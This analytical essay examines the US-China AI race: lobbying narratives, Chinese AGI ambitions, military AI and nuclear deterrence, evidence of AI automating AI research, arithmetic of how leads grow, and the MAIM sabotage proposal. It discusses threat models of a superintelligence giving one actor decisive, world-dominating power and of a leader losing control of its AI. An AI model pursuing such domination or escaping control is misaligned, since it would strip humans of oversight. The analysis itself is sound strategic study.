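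In 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on a study of how technology companies have used the story of a race with China in lobbying. Liu's account in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, begins in 2017, when China's AI plan alarmed American technology and defence circles. A year later Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate about a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

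Defence contractors used the same warning to ask for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter chip controls, citing the danger of China building powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

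The argument also appears in disputes over narrow rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. Both parties in Congress accept the general idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell each spoke of beating China, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

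This history is good evidence of who benefits from the story but weaker evidence that it is false, because a chip investor can still be right about China. Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe what they say. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder has funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations she thinks shaped the Biden administration's views.

The examples also mix two stories. In 2018 Zuckerberg was talking about ordinary commercial competition, which Chinese leaders discussed too. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes Xi telling the Politburo that year that AI was a key lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged it to "win the advantage". So China does see itself as competing in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more persuasive when applied to the narrower story that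 China is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it.

### What Chinese developers say they want

The stated ambitions of Chinese AI founders lend some support to the narrower story. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's destination was AGI. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot because he wanted to attempt a moonshot. In January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

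Alibaba went further in September 2025, when its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* treats the speech as a sign of a shift in China's approach and notes that it sent Alibaba's shares to historic levels. Wu had a financial reason to talk about superintelligence, as American executives do when they talk about China. When Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" in November 2026, he meant AI in general.

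The founders may mean something fairly ordinary by AGI. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to the usual American definition, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The larger difference is over what would follow AGI, since many Americans in the field expect it to lead quickly to superintelligence and a permanent advantage for whoever has it.

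Specialists disagree most about the Chinese government. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* says the two countries are racing to AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national authorities founded in 2020 to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui province have since published their own programmes for general AI.

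Translation accounts for part of the disagreement. Luong explains that the Chinese term in these documents, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is often translated as AGI but can refer to any broadly capable AI, even if it doesn't match human intelligence. Anhui's competition for applications of "general AI" had more than 300 teams and offered subsidies for projects that settled in the province, which looks more like industrial policy than a race to build superintelligence. The stronger meaning, human-level AI, fits the Beijing institute better. Jamestown's claim that AI Plus made a form of AGI a national benchmark is less well supported, because the plan's numerical targets are for devices and agents.

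Chinese laboratories compete with one another and publish their models' weights. A government that expected superintelligence to settle everything would probably gather the country's chips in a few places and keep its best methods secret. Chan compares the Manhattan Project to China's attempt to make its own chips. In the United States, the commission Luong works for recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a similar programme for AGI itself.

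Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's intentions, an AI system's capabilities matter whatever its builders intended. Kimi K3 can help attack a computer network even if Moonshot built it to sell coding assistance. A company that automates AI research to save money could set off the same acceleration as a government that does so to dominate the world. The Chinese state could also redirect private work later, and Graylin reports that it already owns part of DeepSeek.

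A government's intentions do affect how fast those capabilities grow, because they influence how much money and compute it commits. They also affect whether it would accept limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. American policy based on a false belief about China could then make the belief true. Ó hÉigeartaigh still takes the underlying danger seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely.

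### Five races at once

The United States and China may therefore be competing hard without putting the same goal first. Kahl and Mitre's article in *Foreign Affairs*, "The Real AI Race", makes room for this by treating the rivalry as five contests:

| Race | American position, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|
| To innovate, up to AGI | Perhaps a narrow lead, with China only months behind |
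| To use AI in national security | Held back by slow purchasing and late access to new models |
| To use AI in the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing |
| To shape the world's AI technology | Strong in rich countries, weak in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America |
| To the bottom, by neglecting safety | A danger for both countries |

They argue that as powerful models become easier to obtain, being first may not decide the race, and victory will depend on who uses them best. This explains how each country can look like the winner to its own supporters. It also connects the definitions of winning, since a better model helps an army or a factory only if people there can get it and know how to use it.

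The list is less useful when the races conflict. A chip that serves hospitals is not available for training the next model, and Kahl and Mitre do not say in their summary which race should come first. They advise doing well in all of them, which makes sense if every race goes on for decades. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner control of everything else would put nearly all the chips into the race to build it and regard the economic race as a distraction.

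Both countries can grow richer by using AI well, but in national security, a military that uses it well makes its opponent weaker by comparison. Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of merging civilian and military technology gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial AI into weapons and intelligence tools.

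## Would winning mean a lasting military advantage?

Pete Hegseth, who runs the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), thinks the armed forces that adopt AI fastest will win. He wrote in the strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins." He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX the same month that "speed dominates".

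Winning in Hegseth's sense means staying ahead, because the race he describes will continue for the foreseeable future. He called adoption rates "decisive variables" and ordered officials to put the newest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and his list of obstacles to remove includes some in testing and certification. He did not estimate either of the risks he compared.

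### Where better AI helps armed forces

Intelligence analysis is one of the most developed military uses of AI. The Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, maps and reports to help commanders choose targets. Officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the war there, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

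Maven also processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At 500 words a page, that is roughly 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of OpenRouter's daily traffic. Video needs more computing power than text, but a country with far fewer chips than the United States could still process this much text.

A military advantage does not seem to depend on having one particular model either. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as a supplier for Maven after a dispute over Anthropic's rules against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Quick adoption probably matters most. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units.

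Targeting can become faster without becoming better. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the early use of AI for American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased. The increase may have had other causes, but Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm.

In cyber operations, having the best model matters most, because a weaker one may not find a usable flaw at all. In the hacking tests of July 2026, for example, the leading American models beat Kimi K3 by a wide margin. More chips help too, since an attacker can run more copies of the model at once. But a defender with a similar model can find and repair the same flaws.

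Cyber weapons might discourage some wars. In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a commander who suspects hackers are inside a system cannot rely on it in battle. If both sides worry about this, each has more reason not to attack.

Hegseth has ordered a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents that will help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In planning, too, having the best model probably matters most, because one bad step can ruin a long plan. But it may be hard to tell which model is best. Fearon notes that nobody has real test data for a future war, only simulations that rest on many assumptions.

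Autonomous weapons depend more on factories and battlefield experience than on computing power. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A drone that has to work when the enemy jams its radio link can carry only a small model, so giant data centres help it only indirectly. Armed forces also need large numbers of drones and practice using them, which favours whoever adopts them fastest and, in a long war, probably China's manufacturers.

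In logistics, the main difficulty is getting different parts of an organisation to share their records. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that Maven was expanding into supply chains and force readiness, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). He said the war with Iran had shown that the department needed better information about its munitions stocks. Even a highly capable model cannot give an accurate count if stocks are missing from its data, so adoption matters most here too. Yet security approval for new military software can take up to 18 months.

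### How long would a lead last?

Delays like that can cancel a lead in AI models. Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. If the American armed forces take 18 months to approve the American model and the Chinese forces take six to approve their own, China has its model in service in month 13, five months before the United States. If the Americans meet Hegseth's 30-day target, they have theirs in service in month one, a year before China.

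This is the best argument for Hegseth's emphasis on speed, but the advantage could easily shrink. If China also cut its approval time to a month, the American lead would fall from 12 months to seven. The United States would then have to use each new capability within those seven months or lose most of the benefit of having it first.

Some military technologies have given much longer leads. Arbel and Tokson point out that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make chips, stayed ahead for decades. Both technologies require enormous investment, specialised factories and skills that engineers learn through practice and cannot fully write down. A rival that stole the plans for a lithography machine might still be unable to make its parts.

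A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who steals it and has suitable chips can run it. Arbel and Tokson say private companies' networked data centres are easier targets for spies than classified government facilities. Rivals can also learn from published papers, hire researchers or distil a model, which means training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic says three Chinese developers did this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with them.

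Other parts of a military AI system are harder to copy than its model. The chips depend on lithography, so the American advantage in compute may last for years. Hegseth says the United States has data from two decades of military and intelligence operations that no other country can replicate. That data may be less useful against China, since most of it comes from wars with much weaker opponents. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be on the defence industry, where the country that learned to produce weapons far more efficiently would win. That advantage would be hard to copy, but it would depend as much on good government and management as on AI.

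A short lead can still have permanent results if a country goes to war while it has one. Fearon's example is Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. Better AI targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

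### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even a large lead in conventional weapons has limited use against a nuclear-armed country. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to take this ability away. He points to North Korea, which has far fewer people and far less wealth than the United States but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons.

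By contrast, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has held because the weapons and sensors needed to defeat it cost too much, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut their cost to about a tenth for the leading country. That country could then look for its rival's submarines and mobile launchers while building a defence against any missiles that survived.

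Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar cannot penetrate seawater, but Pimpale notes that in some conditions radar satellites can detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them.

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that this would be enough. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean with drones that cannot stay out for long. A defender could confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

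The attacker would also have to destroy every submarine at about the same time. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Even at 99 percent each, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can study, and software trained on pictures of the trucks could greatly reduce the area they have to search. But the countermeasures are cheap. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, suggests hanging nets over roads and building decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites.

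The dispute over missile defence is partly about money. Pimpale gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the attacker can afford to keep adding missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. The defender would also have to shoot at decoys.

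Even a tenfold reduction in costs may be too optimistic. The two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale studied spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on making and launching products, and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two to three. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper as well, because their prices include a lot of engineering and testing. A tenfold reduction would require such savings throughout the supply chain.

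Most space-based interceptors would also be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on AI and deterrence, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost at least $160 million. Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory or deliver them by underwater drone.

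Hacking is harder to assess. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to disrupt the systems that detect incoming attacks and carry orders to nuclear forces. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real systems without risking discovery. Cutting communications also might not prevent a counterattack, because British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell their commanders to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

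Fearon's argument is stronger in the case of the United States and China, because almost every part of an attack would have to work to stop the defender from retaliating with a few surviving weapons. Some American strategists would object that an imperfect attack could still be worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders accepted that view, AI could weaken deterrence long before it could find every submarine.

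The speed of progress also matters. A rival would see the leader deploying thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could respond, but Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the leader already collects. If AI improved faster than the rival could adapt, the rival's forces might be vulnerable for a time. That possibility is central to the idea that the first to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

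### How the search for an advantage makes war more likely

The countermeasures that protect deterrence can start an arms race. If China fears that American AI could find its launchers, it may build more warheads and spread them more widely. American officials may interpret this as preparation for an attack and expand their own forces. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind.

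AI makes the problem worse because its military value is hard to measure. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that they are likely to disagree about how AI has changed the balance of power. Each side could enter a crisis believing it would win. Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race adds to the danger because each side takes the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Hegseth's strategy is public, so Chinese planners can read that American forces will accept imperfect alignment to move faster.

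Leaders might also have less time to decide. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale notes that one fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. A government that feared losing its weapons on the ground might plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Its leader would have only a few minutes to find out whether the alarm was false.

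Militaries can save time by giving software or junior officers more authority, but this makes accidents more likely. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. Several countries have since given assurances that people will remain involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expresses doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, especially a weaker one that was falling behind.

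Conventional forces could escalate quickly too. In the Perry World House collection, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a possible "flash war", which he compares to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on each side would respond to one another and do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening, perhaps too quickly for leaders to use a hotline.

### Can a state afford to hold back?

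The strongest reply is that a country that holds back to avoid these dangers could be at the mercy of one that doesn't. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how this could happen even if nuclear deterrence survived. The leading country would make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. Meanwhile, it could use hard-to-trace cyberattacks to weaken its rival's industry and military research. After enough concessions, the rival would still have its nuclear weapons but little control over anything else.

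According to the post, this is unlikely to work against China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time deterrence gives it to catch up. Russia is more vulnerable because it can barely compete in AI, and small nuclear powers are more vulnerable still. The strategy is also risky for the country making the demands, because it cannot know in advance which demand its rival will refuse whatever the consequences. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome and will accept a greater risk of nuclear war.

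This is a good argument against falling far behind for many years. It is a much weaker argument against spending a few extra months testing a targeting system, because the United States would still have its nuclear forces and most of the world's AI chips during those months. Delay is more dangerous for Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and could lose a war while its main protector was still catching up.

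A country can also be cautious about some military uses of AI while adopting others, such as keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions but using it to track ammunition. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on becoming more resilient and finding ways to counter its rivals' AI weapons. This approach does not depend on reaching AGI first or slowing anyone else down.

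## Would winning mean reaching superintelligence first?

Military leads usually end when the other side catches up, but under the fourth definition of winning, the first country to build superintelligence would keep its lead permanently because it could stop anyone else from building it. *The race to superintelligence*, an August 2025 article in The Spectator, gives the popular version, in which whoever owns the winning model will dominate the world like "a new Alexander the Great".

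### From an intelligence explosion to a Manhattan Project

The first part of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates.

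The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the political part in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could get so far ahead that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. That project could then create a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

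Pimpale suggests a more precise test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has the advantage if it could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continued to improve, and if it might plausibly choose to do so. A weapon that killed 99 percent of humanity might therefore give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

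Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

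In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to win this race by acquiring AGI. This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would assign AI equipment a "DX" rating, which gives orders top priority for supplies. The commission says AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

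### Four premises

The case for treating superintelligence as the finish line has four premises:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress in AI then becomes much faster.
3. Faster progress turns a small lead into a large one.
4. The leader turns that lead into power over its rivals before they can catch up or stop it.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 24 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A government could still reasonably prepare for a 24 percent chance of permanent domination by a rival, but it would be unwise to plan only for that.

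### Is AI taking over AI research?

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence for the first premise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

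Much of research is deciding what to try next, and Claude is getting better at that too. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Google DeepMind's experience was less dramatic. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The first premise is therefore already partly true at one leading company, and is quickly becoming more so, but AI has not yet taken over most of the work at either.

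### Is research getting faster?

AI can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster, because people still have to do the rest. Suppose AI did Anthropic's 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their usual speed. The work would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. By the same calculation, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. The real speed-up at 26 percent could be larger than 1.35 times, since AI also helps with work it does not lead.

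Anthropic's assessment is consistent with this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier does not contradict this, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people.

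OpenAI's figures suggest a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This is strong evidence that something has improved, but the cause is unclear, and human researchers may have found better methods. Models with almost the same loss can also differ widely in ability, as GPT-4o and o1 did.

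Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment in the organisation. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely.

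The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects the speed-up to become much larger soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast is not independent support for the second premise. Overall, the evidence suggests a real speed-up that is probably still below twofold but could grow quickly.

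Research could still run into limits that more intelligence does not remove. Arbel and Tokson point out that each gain from scaling up a model takes a larger increase in resources than the last, and they expect chips, factories and electricity to become the main constraints. A million automated researchers with good ideas would still have to share the chips needed to test those ideas. Compute limits the pace even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

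### How large could a seven-month lead become?

The third premise is mostly arithmetic once we assume a speed, and ten times faster is a reasonable example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of them thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

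Suppose two countries improve their AI at the same pace, with the leader seven months ahead, which is the average lag of Chinese models. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to take over research, which makes the leader's progress ten times faster. The follower continues at the old pace until its own AI reaches the same level seven months later. By then the leader is ahead by 70 months, or almost six years, of progress at the old pace.

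From that point both countries are moving at the same speed, so the gap stops growing. It starts to shrink only when the leader slows down. Suppose each country gets 12 months of rapid progress before it runs out of easy improvements or hardware:

| Months since the leader sped up | Event | Leader's lead, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader speeds up | 7 months |
| 3.5 | Only the leader is fast | 3.2 years |
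| 7 | Follower speeds up | 5.8 years |
| 12 | Leader slows down | 5.8 years |
| 15.5 | Only the follower is fast | 3.2 years |
| 19 | Follower slows down | 7 months |

The follower stays seven months behind the leader. The leader's advantage comes from how much it can do in those seven months.

In this simple model, the largest lead equals the lag multiplied by the speed-up, provided that the rapid phase lasts at least as long as the lag. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War involves a gap of 20 to 30 years. At ten times the old pace, opening that gap requires a lag of two to three years and rapid progress that lasts as long as the lag. A lag of that length is at the upper end of the lead he had in mind. If rapid progress lasted only 12 months, the lead would peak at 11 to 12 years. With a lag of seven months, progress would have to become 34 to 51 times faster to open the same gap.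 With a speed-up of two, which is more than Anthropic reported in August, a seven-month lag produces a lead of only 14 months.

#### Copying, theft and hardware

A follower normally shortens its lag by learning from the leader's published methods and training on the answers of the leader's models. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might stop publishing and keep its best models for its own researchers. ChinaTalk estimates that this would leave Chinese developers at least 13 months behind. In the example, a 13-month lag would grow to about ten years at its largest, so keeping methods and models secret could matter as much as developing them quickly.

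Secrecy fails if someone steals the model. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that he expected China to obtain their key methods, some of which he thought a person could explain in an hour-long call. China could immediately start its own intelligence explosion if it stole an AI system that could do AI research. In the example, a theft after three months would wipe out a 34-month lead.

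But the thief would still need chips to run the stolen researchers. Suppose China had so few that its progress became only four times faster, while the United States continued at ten times. The American lead would grow by six months every month, and seven months after the theft it would reach three and a half years. This assumes that nobody steals the improved models too, but a laboratory that could not protect its first model might easily lose the next one.

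A hardware limit would make the leader's extra gains temporary. If better software can provide only as much improvement as two years at the old pace before further gains need new chips, the leader would use up those gains in 2.4 months and be at most about 29 months ahead. The lead would return to seven months once the follower had made the same improvements. Arbel and Tokson expect something like this, and think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems entered the cycle.

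The lead lasts if each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose the speed of progress doubles at the start and every seven months after that, to two, then four, then eight times the old pace. A follower seven months behind would trail by 14 months of progress at the old pace after the first seven-month stage, 28 after the second and 56 after the third. While the doubling continued, the follower could catch up only through theft or sabotage.

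According to Pimpale, some of Bostrom's contemporaries expected an even faster takeoff, in which explicitly programmed AI would not need long training runs and might go from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. Today's models take months to train, so Pimpale expects the same change to take months or years. Several projects could then be improving rapidly at once. This makes a decisive advantage less likely, though the example shows that a slow takeoff can still produce a large gap.

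### Could the leader use its advantage in time?

A country that is six years ahead in AI research may not be six years ahead in weapons. Its AI might design an interceptor in an afternoon, but workers or robots would still have to build a factory, test prototypes and produce thousands more. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove this limit and the economy to grow by tens of percent a year. Even at 30 percent a year, an economy takes more than two and a half years to double, while the leader in the example has about a year before its advantage begins to shrink.

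The RAND strategist Michael Mazarr gives another reason for doubt in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country will suddenly be ahead in everything. He also thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated and unpredictable for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. He is probably right about factories and laboratories. His argument is less convincing for hacking, where a new ability can be useful on the day a model acquires it.

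Software may therefore be the leader's best chance. Aschenbrenner imagines early superintelligences shutting down an opponent's forces through cyberattacks before anyone had put the technology to wide use. To be decisive, such an attack would have to prevent nuclear retaliation or limit its harm. Pimpale identifies three ways this could happen: the victim's leaders cannot or will not order a counterattack, their weapons do not survive, or the retaliation does not hurt the attacker enough to matter. It would still be difficult to find every submarine and intercept every missile. Superintelligence might overcome these difficulties, but a few years of extra progress would not guarantee that.

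A purely economic route to domination looks slower still. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, even if AI made it 10,000 times more productive. But budgets have grown since then. If one project controlled the roughly $800 billion going into American data centres in 2026, a hundredfold increase in productivity would make its output worth $80 trillion a year, more than half of current world output.

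The winner of such a race might also be a company. Christiano thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by a government than to start taking over the world. If so, an American laboratory could reach superintelligence first and then lose it to the US government. Whichever of them held the AI would also have to be able to control it.

The American atomic monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, is a close historical comparison. For some years afterward, the United States still had a great advantage in practical weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior military officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, but Eisenhower refused, saying that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." By Pimpale's test, the United States lacked the political will that a decisive advantage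 requires.

In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the technology writer Dan Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he sees no reason to think the United States could keep its monopoly, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. The Lowy Institute's Sam Roggeveen replies that being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, when Germany or Japan would have used an atomic bomb to win. It is less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. The value of a brief lead therefore depends on whether the country that holds it is already at war or willing to start one.

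### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

The fourth premise also assumes that rivals would let the leader finish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would not. A leader that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control might put everyone in danger, so either way rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

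*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage deters states from trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. States could interfere with a rival's training run through hacking or other covert operations, and could physically attack its data centres if that failed. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and remaining competitive, but it relies mainly on deterrence.

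The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. A country that waited too long might find that its rival's AI could defend itself, so each would have a reason to act early, on incomplete information.

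*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal in detail for RAND. Mazarr summarises several of its objections. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. And no obvious threshold separates ordinary AI development from a bid for domination, so each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

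The missing threshold is the most serious problem. In the example, the leader's progress becomes ten times faster on a particular day, but nothing visible happens outside its data centres. Its rival might not notice until the leader released a remarkable model, which a cautious leader would not do. A country could make its threats clearer by naming a specific trigger, such as handing AI research over to AI, but it would then need a way to check whether that had happened.

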